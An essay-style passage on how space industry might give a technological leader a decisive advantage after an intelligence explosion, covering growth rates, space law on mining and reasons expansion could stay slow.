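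*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses Russia's expansion as a historical parallel. Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it has remained powerful through several political collapses. In space, a leader could become dominant without fighting or making anyone else poorer.

A one-year lead would not be enough to use the whole solar system. A trip to the asteroid belt takes a year or more with present rockets, and 4,096 seeds of 100 tonnes each weigh almost nothing compared with the belt. But putting a small robot on every large asteroid would take far less time than mining them, and might be enough to claim them.

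In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that accelerating growth would give the leader a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. The author replies that a leader might still outgrow everyone else by using space, or shut others out of it.

Both could be right, depending on how fast industry grows. If it doubled every month, a country with a one-year lead could complete all eight doublings possible on Earth before its rivals started. If it doubled every year, the leader's industry would be only twice as large as that of an otherwise equal rival. The rival would catch up once the leader reached its limits on Earth, unless the leader had continued into space.

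The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space by occupying or using it, but it doesn't clearly forbid mining. Shulman says the treaty makes space the common heritage of all mankind, but that phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which no major space power has ratified. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space. A company could therefore take an asteroid apart and own all of its material without claiming the asteroid itself.

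*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends agreeing on rules well before anyone can exploit resources in space. That seems sensible, because governments would be more willing to share while nobody knows who will get there first. Once the race had started, the leader would have little reason to accept such a deal. Shulman adds that giving each state or person even a small share of the wealth from space would end poverty.

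### Reasons for slow expansion

People expected industry to move into space in the 1970s, when O'Neill's proposal led to conferences, a popular book and a campaigning society. Kümmel, who took part, recalls that the idea was nearly forgotten after O'Neill died and American interest faded. Launches were too expensive, and nothing that people needed was cheaper to make in orbit.

The blogger Puttre, in *When Earth Is No Longer Everything*, thinks this is still true of raw materials. Puttre argues that the price of platinum would crash as the first shipment from an asteroid approached, and that replacing the Earth's resources with ones from space remains far-fetched even if launches keep getting cheaper. The argument is strong for goods used on Earth, but it does not apply to metal that stays in space, where a local supply would save the cost of launching it from Earth.

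Lunar industry does not exist yet, and plans for it are also at an early stage. GESDA expects lunar mines eventually to produce propellant, metals and building materials, first for a base and then for exploration further out. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, but nobody has made one on the Moon. In the same February announcement, Musk said that lunar factories and an electric launcher could put 500 to 1,000 TW of AI satellites into deep space each year, which is 25 to 50 times the world's present energy use.

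Governments could also slow expansion if the great powers agreed to hold back, which Shulman thinks is possible. A treaty that covered only the Earth could instead speed up the move into space, because a strict limit on heat or land would make space more attractive.

Going into space also doesn't require a vast industry there. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* describes several futures that use no more than five times today's energy even though their technology reaches Neptune or beyond, and concludes that energy use and expansion may not be closely linked. People might send probes, telescopes and a few settlers across the solar system while leaving nearly all of the Sun's light unused.
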